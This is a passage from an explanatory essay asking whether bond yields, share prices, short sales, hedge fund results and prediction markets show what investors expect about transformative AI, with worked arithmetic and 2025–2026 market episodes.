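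The risk of extinction affects interest rates through ρ. As in the end-of-the-world bets, borrowers who may not live to repay will accept higher interest. A 50% chance of extinction within a year would justify a rate of up to 100%.

The formula assumes that everybody knows what growth will be, and uncertainty makes the effect much smaller. Suppose that a bond's payment is worth almost nothing to its owner if AI has made everyone rich or killed them. If the chance of this within n years is P, buyers will pay about 1 − P of the usual price, and the yield rises by roughly

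−ln(1 − P)/n.

This shortcut gives results close to those of the fuller model that Chow and colleagues used. They assumed a 15% chance that transformative AI would end the world and an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30% a year.

| Forecast of transformative AI | Chance within 30 years | Rise in 30-year yield, shortcut | Rise in 30-year yield, full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2022 forecast, 2–4% a year | 63% | 3.3 points | 3.1 points |
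| Even odds in every ten years | 88% | 6.9 points | 6.5 points |
| Even odds in every five years | 98% | 13.9 points | 13.0 points |

Real yields in their data had never exceeded 5%, so they concluded that investors gave transformative AI very little chance of arriving within ten years. By the same arithmetic, an investor who gave it a 20% chance of arriving within 30 years would want only 0.7 percentage points more yield. That is too little to distinguish from everything else that moves interest rates, so yields can't rule out that investors hold this view.

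### Real yields in 2026

Yields have risen a good deal since then. The 30-year real yield was 2.75% at the end of March 2026 (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026) and 3.19% on 23 November (*US-Anleihen*, 2026, an article on a German finance site). The government sold ten-year TIPS at a real yield of 1.843% in November 2025 (Enna, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*, 2025). A year later it had to pay 2.903%, the highest yield at such an auction since July 2002 (*Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen*, 2026).

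The 1.6-point rise in the 30-year yield since 2022 has more ordinary explanations than expectations of AI transformation. CNA's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* lists government deficits, expected increases in central bank rates, and heavy borrowing by technology companies. By mid-August 2026, companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds, twice as much as in all of 2025. If such expectations instead explained the whole rise, the shortcut would imply that investors now see a 38% chance of transformation within 30 years.

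That borrowing connects yields to AI, though not in the way Chow and colleagues described. Yields can rise because companies want to build data centers, even if their lenders expect AI to be an ordinary technology. In *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026), Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank suggests that investors may expect a productivity boom, which many gradualists could also accept. Halperin said in March that growth of 5% a year would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates. He thinks yields mainly rule out near-term growth of 10–30%.

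Bond yields still suggest that investors don't expect growth to surge soon. If they gave even odds that growth would jump from 2% to 30% a year at the start of 2029, then with σ at 1, the ten-year real yield should be about 5.6 points higher than it would be without AI. On 23 November the whole yield was 2.78%. However, someone who expects AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027 might not expect output to surge until the late 2030s. A ten-year bond can't test that forecast, because it would be repaid before the surge.

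### Whether yields would rise at all

Some economists dispute the direction of the effect. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that it depends on the kind of economic growth. The formula fits growth that gives people more of what they already buy. But if AI invented a treatment that added 30 healthy years of life, people might save more now to afford it.

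Interest rates also depend on who gains from AI, and two models by the economist Caleb Maresca point in opposite directions. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people expect AI to transfer income from workers to whoever is wealthy when it arrives. They compete to accumulate wealth first, and one-year interest rates reach 10–16% before the AI exists. In his 2026 model, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes, growth rises from 2% to 11% but the return on safe assets falls to nearly zero. AI enriches the owners of risky assets, while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to have less to spend.

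Chow and colleagues had answered an earlier version of this objection. They argued that rich investors have the most influence on prices, so rates would rise even if only a minority gained, and that growth of 30% a year would be impossible without broad benefits. The second argument is weaker against Maresca's example of 11% growth. Which model is right depends on who would own the AI and who would buy bonds, and neither has much to do with when AI will arrive.

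### How yields react to new models

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, inferred investors' views from how bond prices change when AI companies release new models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields tended to fall, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had tried the model early.

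To check whether this was chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. The result was statistically significant over the 15 trading days on either side of the release (p = 0.04 after allowing for the number of bonds tested), but not over 30 days on either side (p = 0.13).

They then divided the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus had moved their median date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases that brought the date forward, with p-values of 0.007 and 0.04 for the two windows, but did not change significantly around the other 13. The pattern held when any one release was removed, but removing certain groups of two or three made it statistically insignificant.

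This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts. With σ at 2, the fall around an average release would mean that investors either expected growth to be 0.049 points a year lower or thought an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, was 0.098 points a year less likely. Either would be an odd conclusion to draw from faster AI progress.

Maresca's second model would explain the result without either conclusion. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose another explanation, based on the government's finances. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises much more than spending, so the government can more easily repay its debts. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would make existing US debt worth $1.3 trillion more. If investors fully accounted for this, ordinary Treasury yields would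 fall by about 0.7 points. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the cost of insurance against a US default, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

The type of model released may also matter. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of models that companies keep on their own computers, but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. That difference would be hard to explain if investors were only learning how close advanced AI is.

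News about AI models also doesn't explain the long rise in yields. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Estimates of it have risen about one percentage point since 2020, but the changes in the three days around each AI release add up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. Investors learn about AI on other days too, so this is evidence against AI as a cause but doesn't rule it out.

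Bad news about AI can lower yields as well. On 15 October 2026 the ordinary ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points to 5.10%, despite two reports of higher-than-expected inflation. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributes the fall to worries about AI and growth. One day proves little, but if yields can fall on both good and bad news about AI, low yields are weaker evidence against short timelines than they seemed in 2023.

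### What a share price contains

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, and a high price for Nvidia's shares fits both main views of AI. On the short-timeline view, AI companies will buy enormous numbers of chips in a race to automate research. On the gradualist view, they will need more chips each year for decades as AI spreads from one industry to the next.

The stock price of a company that develops AI is even harder to interpret. Its profit depends on the size of the market, its share of that market, how much rivals force it to cut prices, and what governments allow. In this illustrative table, three very different futures justify the same stock price.

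| Future | Yearly AI sales | Company's share | Profit margin | Chance that governments allow it | Expected yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful AI, few rivals | $2 trillion | 20% | 25% | 100% | $100 billion |
| Transformative AI, price war | $10 trillion | 20% | 5% | 100% | $100 billion |
| Transformative AI, possible state takeover | $10 trillion | 10% | 20% | 50% | $100 billion |

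Higher interest rates also make distant profits worth less today. If investors require a return of 5% a year, $1 of profit in 20 years is worth 38 cents now, but only 6 cents if expected growth pushes the required return to 15%. Distant profits would then have to be about six times as large to keep the share price the same. A person who expects AI to kill everyone also has no reason to buy Nvidia, because nobody could collect the profits after extinction.

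Better AI can even hurt the companies people most associate with it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence soon, warned in November 2026 that it could weaken the competitive advantages of Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple, according to Sen's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3*. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in Nvidia's shares or the S&P 500 around model releases, even when they separated releases that suggested faster progress from the rest.

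### Short sales and personal bets

A doubter who can't find anyone to bet with can sell AI shares short. They borrow a share, sell it, and later buy one to return to the lender. If the price falls from $100 to $40, they gain $60. If it rises to $300, they lose $200, and there is no limit to how much they can lose.

Timing matters as much as direction. Suppose the share triples to $300 before it collapses to $40. As the price rises, the broker demands more money as security. A short seller who can't provide it has to buy the share back at $300 and take the loss, even though they were right about where the price would end up.

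A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price until a set date, and it limits the owner's loss to what the option cost. But it requires even more precise timing, because it pays nothing if the crash comes a week after it expires.

| | Short sale | Put option | Personal bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible loss | Unlimited | Cost of the option | The stake |
| Deadline | None, but losses can force an early exit | Expiry date | Whatever the bettors agree |
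| What decides the result | A price | A price | Whatever the bettors agree |
| Risk that the other side won't pay | Usually small | Usually small | Depends on the person |

Markets have the practical advantage that traders can bet large sums without negotiating terms, and can leave early if they change their minds. But only a personal bet can be settled directly on whether an AI can write a good novel or do a programmer's job. The outcome of a short sale depends on whether other investors will pay less for a company than they do now.

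### Aschenbrenner's fund

Aschenbrenner based his hedge fund, Situational Awareness, on his forecast that AI would need vast amounts of chips and electricity. The fund gained 193% in 2025 and 439% in the first half of 2026, then lost 67% in July, according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026). With borrowed money, it held about $4 of shares for every $1 of its own capital, so an average fall of 17% in those shares was enough to cause the loss. When its banks demanded more security, it sold most of its publicly traded shares to another hedge fund, Citadel, on 30 July. Those shares rose by 20% or more that day.

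A letter to investors, described in Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says*, reported a 65% loss for the third quarter and an 88.5% gain for the year to September. These figures are compatible, because $100 that grows by 439% becomes $539, and a 65% loss then leaves about $189. Investors who backed the same forecast would have had very different results depending on when they invested. By the end of September 2026, a dollar invested at the start of 2025 would have become about $5.50, while a dollar invested at the end of June 2026 would have shrunk to 35 cents.

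By September the fund was buying again. Its largest disclosed shareholding at the end of that month was about $441 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power, according to a regulatory filing cited in Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026). SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October, though the filing doesn't show whether the fund still owned them.

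Aschenbrenner wrote to his investors that many of his predictions had come true, and that being too early is the same as being wrong. The second claim is true for a fund that can run out of money, but not for a forecaster. His revenue forecasts test his views better than his returns do. He expects the leading AI companies' combined annualized revenue to exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) gives his fund's projections for Anthropic alone as $420 billion or $1.2 trillion, depending on how tight the constraints on growth are. Analysts expected the company to take in about $130 billion over all of 2027.

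### Burry's bets against AI shares

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, has been the best-known trader betting against AI stocks. Quartz's *‘Big Short’ investor Burry bets against Nvidia and Palantir* (2025) reports that his firm's filing for the third quarter of 2025 showed bets of about $187 million against Nvidia and $912 million against Palantir, a data analysis company. These figures are the value of the shares that his options cover, which can be many times what the options cost.

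Nvidia's share price moved against Burry's bet for much of the next year. The shares were still up more than 12% for the year in August 2026, when he added to his short position. According to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Buys NVDA Calls As A 'Hedge'*, he did so because he thought Nvidia would soon lose its near-monopoly and its profit margins would fall. An investor could agree with both predictions and still expect superhuman AI in 2027.

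On 12 November Burry doubled his put options on the Nasdaq 100 index. Dagens PS's *Michael Burry dubblar insatsen mot Nasdaq* calculates that the index had to fall by about a fifth, to around 21,600, for the options to be worth anything when they expired in early 2027. NDTV Profit's *The Man Who Called the 2008 Crash Has Turned Bullish* (2026) reports that before the end of the month he had sold them all and was buying shares, and that Nvidia was about 39% below its October peak. Put options can gain value as the index falls, well before it reaches the agreed price, because it becomes more likely to get there. Burry says his put trades were profitable, but he closed his investment firm in 2025 and there are no published accounts to show by how much.

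Nvidia's share price fell even though, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Nvidia And The Next AI Trade* reports, its quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year, to $115.8 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) adds that investors were worried about company debt, a possible slowdown in AI development, and whether Democratic wins in the midterm elections would delay data centers. None of this shows that AI was becoming less capable, and METR had just found that progress was speeding up at Anthropic.

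### Why a profit proves little

A profitable trade supports a forecast only if the profit was more likely with the forecast right than with it wrong. Suppose AI shares have a 60% chance of a large fall at some point in a given year if AI progress is gradual, and a 50% chance if it is about to speed up. By the scoring used for the Olympiad bet, a large fall would favor the gradualist by only

log₂(0.60/0.50) ≈ 0.26 bits.

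Chow and colleagues suggested that people with short timelines should bet against long-term government bonds, and noted that Paul Christiano had written about doing so. They described a fund of long-term TIPS whose price falls by about 20% for each one-point rise in yields. The 1.6-point rise in yields since the end of 2022 would have cut its price by roughly a third. Short sellers would have gained from that fall, minus the interest they owed, even if deficits and central banks had caused the entire rise in yields.

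Newspapers also tend to cover the investors with the most extreme results. If 1,000 people each make a risky trade with a 5% chance of a huge gain, about 50 will succeed and seem to have predicted the outcome.

### Prediction markets

Prediction markets seem to avoid these problems, because traders can bet on the event itself. A typical contract pays $1 if something happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 15 cents suggests a probability of about 15%. Around the end of 2025, The Information reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, implied an 11–15% chance that OpenAI would announce within the next year that it had developed AGI.

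That is a forecast of an announcement, which the company could make too early, too late or never. Manifold traders, who were betting play money, gave even odds that AGI would arrive before 2036. The Metaculus question that Andrews and Farboodi used is more demanding. It requires a single system to show general robotic ability, to do well on several tests of knowledge, and to pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. An AI could automate most office work and still fail on the robotics. The three questions are about different events, so their answers can't be averaged into one date.

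Chow and colleagues excluded Metaculus, which isn't a betting market, and the play-money market Manifold from their argument that markets are efficient. In a real-money market, traders can profit by correcting mistakes, and those with better information have a reason to bet more. Play-money traders can forecast well, but they mostly risk their reputations.

Real money doesn't help much if few people trade. With only a few hundred dollars of offers near the current price, one enthusiast can move the price by several points, and it may stay there because nobody else is paying attention. The Information reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in one week. But a bet on a model release resolves within weeks, whereas a bet on AGI may take years.

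Long waits distort prices even when there are many traders. Suppose they agree that an event has probability p, but could earn r a year elsewhere, and the market pays no interest on their stakes. Buying "yes" is worthwhile only below p/(1 + r)^n, where n is the number of years until the market settles. Buying "no" is worthwhile only if the price of "yes" is above

1 − (1 − p)/(1 + r)^n.

Between these two prices, nobody gains by correcting the market. The table shows the range at an interest rate of 5%.

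| Years until settlement | If the true chance is 2% | If the true chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–7% | 48–52% |
| 3 | 2–15% | 43–57% |
| 10 | 1–40% | 31–69% |

A ten-year market could therefore show a 40% chance of an event that every trader considered almost impossible. The effect is smaller over one year. At 5% interest, the 11–15% price for an OpenAI announcement could persist even if traders put the true chance at 7–11%. As in personal bets, "yes" is less attractive because money may be worth less after AGI.

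Company employees may know in advance how a market will resolve. The Information reported that companies were rushing to stop staff from using confidential information on prediction markets. An OpenAI employee who knew that no announcement was planned could sell "yes" at 15 cents with little risk. This would move the price closer to the truth, but outsiders would lose money to the employee. If outsiders expect that to happen often, they will stop trading, leaving even fewer people to correct the market's mistakes.
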